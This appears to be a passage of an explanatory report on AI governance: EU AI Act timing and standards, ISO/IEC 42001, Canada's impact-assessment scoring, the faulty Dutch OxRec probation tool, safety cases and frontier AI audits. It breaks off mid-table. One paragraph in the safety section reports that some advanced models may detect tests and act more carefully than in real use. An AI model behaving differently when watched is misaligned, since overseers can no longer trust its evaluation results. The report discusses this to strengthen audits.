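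A system already in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an old CV screener for years without the high-risk requirements applying to it. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the company first sold its flagging software in 2025, the requirements will apply from 2028 if it redesigns the software that year, or from August 2030 if it leaves the design unchanged.

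A form should record when the system first went on the market and when its design last changed. It should also avoid the word "compliant" for duties that don't apply yet. In December 2026, good answers about Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act show that a company is preparing for those duties. Data protection and discrimination law already apply, as do the Act's prohibitions.

The amendment also changed some duties that were already in force. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A legal annex written in June 2026 would now contain the wrong criterion, although the training records attached to the form would still be as useful.

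### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires test data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal.

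Publishing that reference creates a presumption of conformity. Regulators then assume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. Providers can ignore the standard and show that they meet the requirements in another way, but this will usually take more work.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, EN 18286, in July and describes its subject as "a quality management system for organizations that provide AI systems". Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows it now benefits from a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Following the standard fully in August, before it took effect as a harmonised standard, would not have given a provider this presumption.

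Article 17 covers how a provider organises its work, including its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. The requirements for the product itself are in Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC calls EN 18286 one of the first building blocks and says the wider set of standards will support areas including risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Until the Official Journal lists standards for the product requirements, a provider has to make its own case that, for example, its data are representative enough or its oversight is good enough.

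The standards may also change soon after they appear. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) said that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. The committee would then address the consultation comments in the next version. This was a reasonable response to the delays, but it means that a form citing a standard needs to give the version.

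The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission for more openness about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, November 2026). This matters to people outside the standards committees because the committees will in practice decide much of what "sufficiently" means.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

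Companies often answer questions about compliance by attaching an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An outside body examines the management system before awarding a certificate. The certificate doesn't cover any of the organisation's AI products.

A reader should first check the certificate's scope. It might cover the company's main development office but not the small firm the company bought last year, which maintains the flagging software. The standard also requires a statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. A buyer can ask for this document too.

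Even a certificate with the right scope doesn't show whether anyone tested the current version of the software or whether an official can dismiss a flag. If the company assessed the risk of mistaken flags, decided that a 40% error rate was acceptable because officials review every claim, and recorded its reasons, it might well satisfy the standard. That wouldn't settle whether the agency and its claimants should accept that error rate.

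The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act either. Buscemi and colleagues describe the standard as a set of process requirements without procedures for verifying compliance with the Act. The presumption for Article 17 comes from EN 18286, which Smith describes as a home-grown European standard in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Certified companies have probably done some of the work EN 18286 requires, but they would still need to compare the two standards clause by clause.

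A certificate is useful evidence about an organisation's habits. If the benefits agency were choosing between two suppliers, it should still ask both for their test results. If the results were similar, it could reasonably prefer the supplier with a certified system for tracking versions and handling complaints.

### Where a completed assessment has legal effect

In some places, completing an assessment changes an organisation's legal position, whatever the result. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, makes a recent bias audit a condition of using certain hiring software, so an employer that uses the software without one breaks the law even if the software is fair.

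In April 2025 the White House budget office set a similar condition for US federal agencies. In memorandum M-25-21, it instructed them to complete an impact assessment before deploying AI with a high impact on people's rights, safety or access to services. The instruction covered only federal agencies, and no general federal law makes a completed AI assessment a defence for private companies.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of uses, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant can avoid liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing. Discovery through an internal review also counts, provided the defendant substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the generative AI profile from the US standards institute NIST. A company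 might argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is such a framework, so a certificate to that standard could help it in Texas, even though the certificate creates no presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

The Texas defence depends on discovering a violation, so a form with an honest "No" and a record of what happened next could protect a company better than a form with only "Yes" answers. This gives staff a reason to answer candidly, whereas a law that only required a completed form would encourage them to finish it quickly.

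Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The AI Office must produce a questionnaire for this, including an automated tool, and an agency may refer to its data protection assessment rather than repeat it. From December 2027, an agency that introduces a new flagging system will be carrying out a legal duty when it completes the questionnaire. But a thorough answer could describe serious harm. If the agency writes that families may wrongly lose their income and does nothing about it, there will be a strong case against it even though it completed the assessment.

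### One question from a recruitment checklist

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed sets of questions for the AI Act so far. Researchers worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. The questions are for a provider that builds recruitment software on another company's language model without training it further. The software reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for a recruiter.

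One question is whether the test data are representative of the applicants expected for each type of job, by gender, age, disability, ethnicity, education and so on. Suppose a provider tested its software on 2,000 past applications, 100 of them from disabled people. The provider expects about 5% of future applicants to be disabled, so it answers Yes and attaches a breakdown of the data.

The breakdown is good evidence that somebody compared the test data with the expected applicants, but it doesn't show that the test could detect unfair treatment. If the 2,000 applications cover 20 types of job, there may be only five disabled applicants for each type. The provider could add 400 more applications from disabled people to get a more reliable result, but the data would then no longer match the expected mix. Punzi and colleagues ask about sample size and proportions separately, but a provider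 needs to answer those questions together.

A Yes also does not show what results the software produces. It could score disabled applicants lower even with perfectly representative data. Another guiding question covers this and calls for statistical tests of whether performance differs between groups.

Even with good answers to all of these questions, a lawyer would still have to decide several things:

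- **Whether the system is high-risk.** Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Legal 500 reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the system's actual influence on the decision matters most. A recruiter who formally makes the final choice doesn't necessarily take the software out of the high-risk category.
- **Which data the law covers.** The questions concern test data only. Article 10 limits its data requirements in this way for systems that don't use techniques involving the training of AI models. Here the provider trained nothing, but the company that supplied the language model did, and a lawyer has to decide whether the limit still applies.
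- **Whether the data are "sufficiently representative".** The Act ties this to the system's intended purpose. Data from one country's applicants might be enough for a local employer but not for a company that recruits across Europe.
- **Whether the provider could lawfully use the data.** Disability and ethnicity are specially protected under EU data protection law. A provider may use such data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary, other data wouldn't be good enough, and it meets conditions on security, access and deletion.
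- **Whether the hiring process breaks other laws.** Employment and discrimination law apply to the employer's decisions, however good the provider's test data are.

The rule on protected data also shows why legal references need regular checks. The checklist cites Article 10(5), but the Digital Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. A provider that followed the checklist would probably still take the right steps but would cite a deleted provision.

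Sometimes a provider can't answer because it lacks information about the model it builds on. Punzi and colleagues explain that the supplier of a general-purpose model has to give such companies only a high-level description. The fuller technical documentation is for the AI Office and national authorities. The recruitment provider must still show that its own product meets the requirements. The Act requires the two companies to settle access to information in a written agreement, which a large bank can negotiate more easily than a small software firm. If a supplier refuses to explain how its model handles CVs in different languages, the provider should record the refusal and consider another supplier.

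The researchers haven't yet tested their questions with users in real recruitment projects, and 488 questions is a lot for any team. This question would be more useful if teams had to answer it with figures, for example "How many test applications came from each group, for each type of job, and how did the software's error rate differ between them?" A lawyer could use those figures to judge whether the data were sufficient.

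## What the answers show about safety

The benefits agency's flagging system could be lawful, and every strong answer on its page could be true, while the system still does serious harm. In the earlier example, officials dismissed 300 mistaken flags in a month but upheld another 100 mistaken ones. If the agency stops payment whenever an official upholds a flag, about 100 people a month wrongly lose their income. Only 14 claimants got payments back last quarter, so the agency has left most of these mistakes uncorrected.

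### Three claims about safety

When people call an AI system safe, they may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety procedures exist | The agency has a procedure for stopping the system | The procedure, the post responsible for it, and records of staff using it |
| The system passed certain tests | Version 2.1 met its target for mistaken flags on 5,000 old claims | The test cases, the pass mark, the results and the version tested |
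| The system is acceptably safe in use | Mistaken flags rarely cost anyone their income, and the agency soon puts right those that do | The possible harms, how often each occurs in live use, proof that the safeguards work together, and a decision on how much harm is acceptable |

A form mostly shows whether an organisation has procedures, because staff can attach them as documents and nearly every organisation has similar ones. It can also collect test results, but a form written for all kinds of AI can't specify the right tests or pass marks for each system.

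The third claim depends on facts specific to one workplace, such as how long a family can manage without a payment. It also includes a value judgment. No test can determine whether 100 wrongly stopped payments a month are acceptable, so someone with the authority must decide and give reasons.

### What a form can miss

A form can only cover hazards its designer thought of. Manheim, Martin and colleagues give an example in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025). People had assumed that language models, which only produced text, couldn't carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT used several copies of a model to work through multi-step plans, a risk no internal audit had tested for. At the benefits agency, the unlisted hazard might be that eligible people stop applying because they fear being accused of fraud. Asking claimants and officials an open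 question ("What harm have we left out?") would reveal some of these hazards, but not those nobody has imagined yet.

The system can also change after someone completes the form. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and then gained image features in less than a year. Even if the software stays the same, the data can change. If a recession brings in thousands of self-employed claimants with irregular incomes, version 2.1 may make many more mistakes, although the version number on the form is still correct.

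*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests stating the assumptions behind each finding and withdrawing the finding when an important assumption no longer holds. The agency could write that its test results for version 2.1 apply only while self-employed people make fewer than 10% of claims.

Auditors can easily miss interactions between systems when each system has its own form. For example, the agency might send its flags to the housing office, whose software suspends rent support for anyone flagged. Both systems might pass their own audits, yet a family could lose its income and its home because of one mistaken flag. The form should cover which other systems receive the output and what they do with it. Auditors can also miss how users respond to a system. Claimants who learn that changing their address triggers a flag may stop reporting their moves.

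Finally, some AI models may notice signs that they are being tested and act more carefully than they would in ordinary use, which would make good test results weaker evidence of safety. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Testers can make the test look more like real work and compare the results with records of live use, but neither step fully solves the problem. This concern applies to advanced language models and agents, not to the agency's simple scoring model.

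### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with an agent that could, very occasionally, suspend the payments of everyone in a street. The agency wants to show that this happens less than once in 10,000 claims. The formula for a clean sample of claims also works here. Solving it for the number of independent trials, n, gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

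The agency therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure to support the claim with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at 1,000 claims a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 250 years |

If one failure occurs during testing, the agency needs about 47,400 trials in total. Small tests provide very little information about rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 claims would find no failures about 90% of the time.

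A computer could run 30,000 invented claims overnight, but the tests might not be independent. If a tester writes 300 claims and makes 100 slight variations of each, all the variations of a claim may succeed or fail together. The test could then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. The invented claims also have to resemble real ones, and the result applies only to the version tested.

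Because rare failures are hard to rule out, it makes sense to limit the damage they can do. The agency could set its payment system to block any suspensions beyond the first 20 each day unless the director approves them. Testing that block takes only a few trials, because a tester can trigger it deliberately.

### The Dutch probation service's risk scores

The Dutch probation service used a risk-assessment tool that had a published validation study. Its users were trained and a person made every final judgement, but the tool still gave wrong figures for more than seven years.

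OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, uses 13 facts about a suspect or convicted person, such as age and drug use, to estimate their chance of offending again within one or two years. It also places them in a low, medium or high risk category. Probation workers used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 when preparing advice for prosecutors and courts.

The Netherlands' Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its findings in February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"). Inspectors had read the source code, the design documents and the version history. They found three faults in the service's software, all present since it began using the tool in 2018:

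- The software applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison, and the other way round. This made the estimates too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners.
- It treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. For this group, the two faults cancelled out, so repairing only the first would have given them the wrong formula.
- It gave drug use a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the estimate of general reoffending, which made the risk look too low.

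The service had also left out two of the original tool's questions. One was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The software scored everyone as if they had no such illness, so it underestimated the risk for those who did. The service removed the other question, about migration background, to avoid discrimination. The inspectors accepted that there can be good reasons to remove a question, but said the service should then have retrained the model.

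To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran all of the roughly 2.9 million possible sets of answers through both the correct and the faulty calculations. The faulty calculation gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending in 21% of them, and the category was too low about twice as often as too high. For violent reoffending, the category was wrong in about 6%. The simulation counted every set of answers once, however rare it was in practice, so these percentages are not shares of real cases. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), is therefore misleading when it says that the risk was wrong in about a quarter of recommendations.

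There was limited evidence for even the correct formula. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also used it for people outside prison and for unconvicted suspects. In the Dutch validation study, a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who didn't in about 68% of comparisons. The figure in Sweden was 75%, and chance alone would give 50%.

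### How long the faults lasted

The inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused the tool on 12 February 2026. When a member of parliament asked why the tool hadn't been paused sooner, state secretary Van Bruggen replied that staff first needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice (*Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026).

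The government's response to the inspectors, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed the advice, because the advice always rested on human judgement. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the service's director thought it very unlikely that anyone had left prison too early or received a longer sentence because of the tool, but could not rule it out. If probation workers had recorded their own estimates before seeing the score, there would be some evidence either way. The service could still recalculate scores from any answers it has kept and count how many people it placed in the wrong category.

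Meanwhile, the public paperwork looked reassuring. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry of 15 December 2025 lists the tool as in use and says that there is "always meaningful human intervention", that staff are trained and that researchers had validated the tool on Dutch data. It doesn't mention the software faults, although the service had known about them for months. Another probation organisation's entry in the register, updated four days after the pause, lists OxRec as "In development", gives no start date and doesn't mention that courts had been receiving the tool's scores since 2018.

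### Which questions would have exposed the faults

The Dutch customs service, Douane, has a detailed checklist for its own algorithms. Each item has a requirement, a risk and, in most cases, suggested evidence. The table applies some of the checklist's questions, and some simpler ones, to OxRec as it was before the inspection.

| Question | Truthful answer | Would it have exposed the swapped formulas? |
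|---|---|---|
| Has anyone validated the tool on Dutch data? | Yes | No. The study gave the right formulas, but the software applied them to the wrong people. |
| Does a person make the final judgement? | Yes | No. A wrong percentage looks much like a right one. |
| Does anyone test changes to the software? | Possibly | No. The faults were there from the first day. |
| Do the people in the training data resemble those the tool assesses? | No | No, but it would have exposed the reliance on old Swedish data. |
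| Did the responsible manager approve the launch after an acceptance test? | Unknown | Only if an auditor had opened the test file and looked for a comparison with the published formula. |
| How do the scores compare with later reoffending, for prisoners and for others? | Nobody checked regularly | Probably. |
| For ten invented people, five of them serving long sentences, does the software match the published formula? | No | Yes, in an afternoon. |

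The question about later reoffending needs to be answered separately for prisoners and for other people. The swap raised one group's scores and lowered the other's, so an average for everyone could have hidden much of the error.

The last question would have worked because the developers had published the formula and its weights. A company that sells secret software could answer a similar question by giving the auditor a separate reference calculation. This doesn't work for a large language model, which has no short formula to compare with its output.

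### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases. The people who write one state the main claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. They also have to explain why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the main one.

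The benefits agency's main claim might be that the flagging system wrongly costs no more than five people a month their income, and that each of them gets it back within a week. The argument could have three parts:

- Payment continues until an official decides. Repeated tests of the payment system support this.
- Officials dismiss nearly all mistaken flags. The evidence is the planted-error test, in which they caught 48 out of 64, or 75%.
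- People who wrongly lose payments soon get them back. The evidence is the record of 14 restored payments last quarter.

The second part fails because officials who miss a quarter of the 400 mistaken flags a month will uphold 100. To get down to five without improving the reviews, the agency would need software that made only 20 mistaken flags a month. The third part fails too, since 14 restored payments are far too few. The agency had all these figures, but its form never required anyone to combine them.

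A safety case also gives critics specific claims to challenge. A claimants' group could argue that five people a month is too many, or that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. The main weakness is that the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes the safety case, and its staff may look only for supporting evidence. A good reviewer therefore asks what would make each claim false and whether anyone has looked for it.

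### Testing the model and seeing inside it

Direct evaluation means running the model on chosen tasks and measuring what it does. Testers may also try to make it fail, a practice called red-teaming. Unlike a form, this can reveal hazards that nobody listed. If a tester gets an agent to suspend a payment without approval, the agency knows the failure is possible, regardless of what is in the manual. But someone with more time or a better idea might still cause a failure that the tester could not.

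Evaluations also lose value if the developer has seen the questions. Manheim and colleagues mention FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems used to test AI, where OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even if a company never trains on such material, it may choose the model version that happens to score best on the test.

An auditor's findings depend on how much of the system they can see. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. He could see this risk because the list of inputs was public. The inspectors found the swapped formulas after they gained access to the service's own software.

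For advanced AI, deeper access can include the model's internals, the training process, the company's safety decisions and interviews with staff. Companies have good reason to protect some of this, because a leak could help competitors or attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting part of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

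Access is less useful to an auditor when a company hasn't kept records. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. Without records, an auditor with complete access could test the current model but might never find out which data was used to build it.

### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

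*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outside auditors check the safety and security claims of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because unreleased models can also cause harm.

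The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The authors recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more closely at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

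A company audited at a high level is not necessarily safe. An AAL-2 audit could find serious dangers that an AAL-1 audit might miss. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without publishing the audit's conclusions would therefore tell customers very little.

Manheim and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of developing AI standards are inadequate and can do harm. Different bodies write inconsistent standards that soon go out of date. Internal audits easily become "safety-washing", which makes a company look safe without making it safer, and standards led by industry lack credibility. They propose a permanent audit standards board, similar to bodies in accounting and aviation, that would keep revising its methods and consulting the people affected. Auditors would examine a company's safety culture and how it develops its models, as well as test the finished product.

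*Frontier AI Auditing* answers some of these criticisms. It proposes audits of whole organisations, continuous monitoring and a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. It acknowledges that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". But its plan relies on a large market of private auditors, and some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from that market. This is a good reason to set up the oversight body early, though it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

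Companies could capture a standards board, as Manheim and colleagues acknowledge they have captured standards and regulation in other industries. A board that consults everyone may also struggle to keep up with new models. Both works draw mainly on experience in other industries, and neither has yet shown that its proposal would prevent harm from AI. Governments should therefore try these audits on a few companies and publish what the auditors found and missed.

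### The case for checklists

Deeper methods can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

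Checklists are cheap and good at finding known omissions. An ordinary form could have revealed several of the probation service's problems within a day: nobody had assessed the privacy risks of its risk-assessment algorithms, no single person or body was responsible for maintaining the algorithms, and there was no schedule for revalidating them. The inspectors themselves worked from a framework with fixed themes, and under one of these, technical robustness, they read the code and recalculated the scores. A checklist can lead to a thorough examination if its items require this kind of work.

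Few agencies could afford a safety case for every tool they use. The benefits agency could use its form to decide which systems need one, by asking whether a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their income or freedom, how many people it could affect before anyone noticed, and how quickly staff could reverse it. The flagging system would need a safety case, and the agency should finish it before renewing the contract.

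## Scoring the form and stating the result

Once an auditor has checked the answers, the agency's director will probably want a single number. The simplest way to get one is to divide the number of items the agency met by the total number of items.

### What a total assumes

Suppose a second benefits agency buys the same flagging software and completes a ten-item form. Each item is worth 10% of the score, and the pass mark is 80%.

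| Item | Met? |
|---|---|
| 1. The director approved this use of the system in writing | Yes |
| 2. The manual names the post that decides flagged claims | Yes |
| 3. Officials can dismiss a flag without anyone's approval | Yes |
| 4. Officials have at least ten minutes per flagged claim | Yes |
| 5. Training covers the system's past mistakes | Yes |
| 6. The log records every decision | Yes |
| 7. Someone at the agency can stop the system at any time | No |
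| 8. Letters explain how claimants can appeal | Yes |
| 9. The test results are for the version in use | Yes |
| 10. The agency keeps a list of the personal data the system reads | Yes |

The agency passes with 90%, although nobody there can stop the system. If a faulty update began halting payments on a Friday evening, families could go without money until the company's engineers came back on Monday.

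Adding up the answers assumes that the items are equally important, so that keeping a list of personal data counts as much as being able to stop the system. It also assumes that strength on one item makes up for weakness on another. That is sometimes reasonable, since giving officials five extra minutes per claim might make up for brief training, because both help them notice mistakes. But more training can't make up for officials having no way to stop the software.

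On this form, 56 combinations of answers reach 80%, and in ten of them nobody can stop the system. The problem can get worse if the form leaves N/A answers out of the calculation. The score then rises to 100% when the agency ticks N/A for item 7 because the company runs the servers.

A designer could give item 7 more weight. With three points for item 7 and one for each of the others, the agency would get 9 out of 12, or 75%, and fail. But this works only for an item that carries more than 20% of the points, and at most four items can.

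Equal weights also favour some subjects over others, because a subject counts for more of the total when the designer writes more items about it. The AI Verify Foundation lists 106 checks on its website, including 17 on safety, nine on human agency and oversight, and one on explainability. An organisation that failed all nine oversight checks could still meet 97 of the 106, or 92%. The foundation avoids this by counting the checks for each principle separately and giving no overall total.

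### Essential items and profiles

Another method is to make some items essential, so that failing any of them means failing the whole form. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats all audit criteria as essential, so a system must meet every one to count as compliant. The Netherlands Court of Audit used a similar rule, failing any algorithm with a high remaining risk on an important element. Under such a rule, the second agency fails until somebody there can stop the system.

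The main drawback is that a near miss on an essential item counts the same as a complete failure. If the criterion is ten minutes per claim, an agency that allows nine and a half gets the same result as one that allows 40 seconds. Designers may also be tempted to call everything essential, and managers would then spend their time negotiating exceptions. It makes sense to limit the list to a few safeguards that nothing else on the form can replace. For the benefits agency, the list might require that someone can stop the system, officials can dismiss a flag, and claimants can get wrong decisions reversed.

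A profile gives a result for each area and no total. It would show a board that the second agency did well on records and badly on control. But a profile doesn't settle whether the agency may use the system, and the agency could advertise its best result and leave out the others. The two methods work well together. A board can require the essential items before the system may run and use the profile to see what to improve.

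Totals are still useful for less important decisions. An agency can compare its score with last year's if the items haven't changed, or use scores to decide which of its systems to examine first. Canada's federal government uses a total to decide how many safeguards a system needs.

### How Canada calculates its score

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this applies even if an officer makes the final decision, so a Canadian department couldn't exempt a system like the benefits agency's on those grounds.

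The official text of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The calculation has four steps:

1. The answers on risk produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Data can contribute 55 points, impact on people and the environment 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.
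2. The answers on mitigation produce a separate score of up to 77 points. Consultation can contribute 10, and measures such as data checks, audit trails and privacy protection can contribute 67.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage, places the system in one of four impact levels.

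The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the safeguards for each level. The table shows the human involvement and approval that the directive's April 2023 text requires.

| Level | Score | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Same as Level I | No special approval |
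| III: high | 51–75% | People must be able to intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision | The deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Same as Level III | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Secretariat's proposals from November 2024, in *Text changes to the Directive*, kept the division between Levels II and III but added duties at every level. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would also review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. These were proposals, so a department should check the amended directive before relying on this wording.

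### How a system drops a level

Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 52%, or about 88 points, which puts it in Level III. The department also gets 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%. The tool then deducts 15% of the raw score:

52% × 0.85 = 44.2%

The system falls to Level II. Under the 2023 text, a person would no longer have to make the final decision, and the deputy head would no longer have to approve the system. The same can happen to any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58.8%.

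The deduction is defensible because good safeguards reduce risk, and departments have more reason to adopt them if they get credit. But a department can earn it through measures that do little to replace a human decision. Better privacy protection, for example, wouldn't help a family whose claim the system had wrongly refused.

The 80% threshold also means that a single mitigation point can make a large difference. With 61 points, the department gets no deduction and stays in Level III, but one more point would lower its risk score by about 13 points. A department could get no points for consultation and still qualify for the deduction, because the other measures are worth up to 87% of the maximum.

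The rule for missing information is more worrying. The Secretariat instructs departments to select the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is sensible for mitigation, since a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on the risk questions, a department that doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong decision lasts would get a lower score than one that has found out it lasts for years. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until somebody investigates them.

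Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they can correct early guesses. They must publish the final results and provide supporting documents on request.

### How departments use the assessment

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system used on Employment Insurance claims describes a situation close to the benefits agency's. The raw and final scores are both 30, so the system got no deduction. It was in Level I, which required no peer review and no notice to claimants. The department said that officers recalculate a file if the client asks about it. This safeguard is useful, but people are less likely to ask if nobody has told them about the system.

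*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, but applicants relied on one another to guess how the department had reached its decisions. The assessment also did not adequately capture the long waits and uncertainty that were a large part of their experience. People who post on Reddit may be more worried than other applicants, and their posts can't establish whether the system caused any particular delay. But the study points to a general weakness of scores: a harm adds no points unless somebody has written a question about it.

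Departments also assess themselves, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, notes that the online form calculates the score as the user answers. A department could therefore see which answer would bring the score below a threshold. Publishing the results lets outsiders object, but they would need to know the system well to recognise a doubtful answer.

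The government has tried to fix some of the problems. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges in their *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 update added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more space for explanations. The 2024 proposals would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to correct problems. Such records would help show whether a system in Level I really had little impact.

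### What an auditor can conclude

Canada's assessment assigns a risk level, but an auditor may have to give a conclusion that other people can rely on. Two standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board describe the auditor's main choices.

Under ISRS 4400, the standard for agreed-upon procedures, the agency and the auditor agree on exact steps, and the auditor carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. A finding might be, "We compared 60 flagged claims with the payment records. In all 60, payment continued until an official made a decision." Readers have to judge whether 60 claims are enough and whether the procedures covered what matters. The agency could have agreed only to procedures it expected to go well. The standard doesn't itself require the auditor to be independent, so readers should check that too.

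ISAE 3000 covers assurance on subjects other than past financial information. Here the auditor has to gather enough evidence to support a conclusion, which can take two forms:

- **Limited assurance.** The auditor does less work and reports whether anything came to light that suggests a failure. For example: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that officials did not review flagged claims as the criteria require."
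- **Reasonable assurance.** The auditor does enough work to give a positive opinion, such as: "In our opinion, officials reviewed flagged claims, in all material respects, as the criteria require." This is a high level of assurance, but the auditor can still be wrong.

The limited assurance wording "nothing has come to our attention" means little without a description of the auditor's work, and readers can easily mistake it for a clean result. If the auditor finds a serious problem, they can qualify the conclusion or give an adverse one. If they can't get enough evidence, they may have to decline to give a conclusion.

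Assurance also requires suitable criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criterion "Officials review every flagged claim" may be understandable, but it isn't complete if the auditor's conclusion is meant to cover whether claimants get the right decision.

According to the same framework, an effective external audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or fail, so that people can act on it. That is a good reason to prefer assurance where clear criteria exist. But human oversight has no accepted pass mark yet, so detailed findings without an overall opinion will often be more useful than an opinion based on a criterion the agency chose itself.

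### A result for the benefits agency

The following invented statement concerns the original benefits agency, which can stop its system. It reports findings from agreed procedures.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version 2.1 of the flagging software, used to choose benefit claims for review by an official. |
| Period | 1 April to 30 September 2026. |
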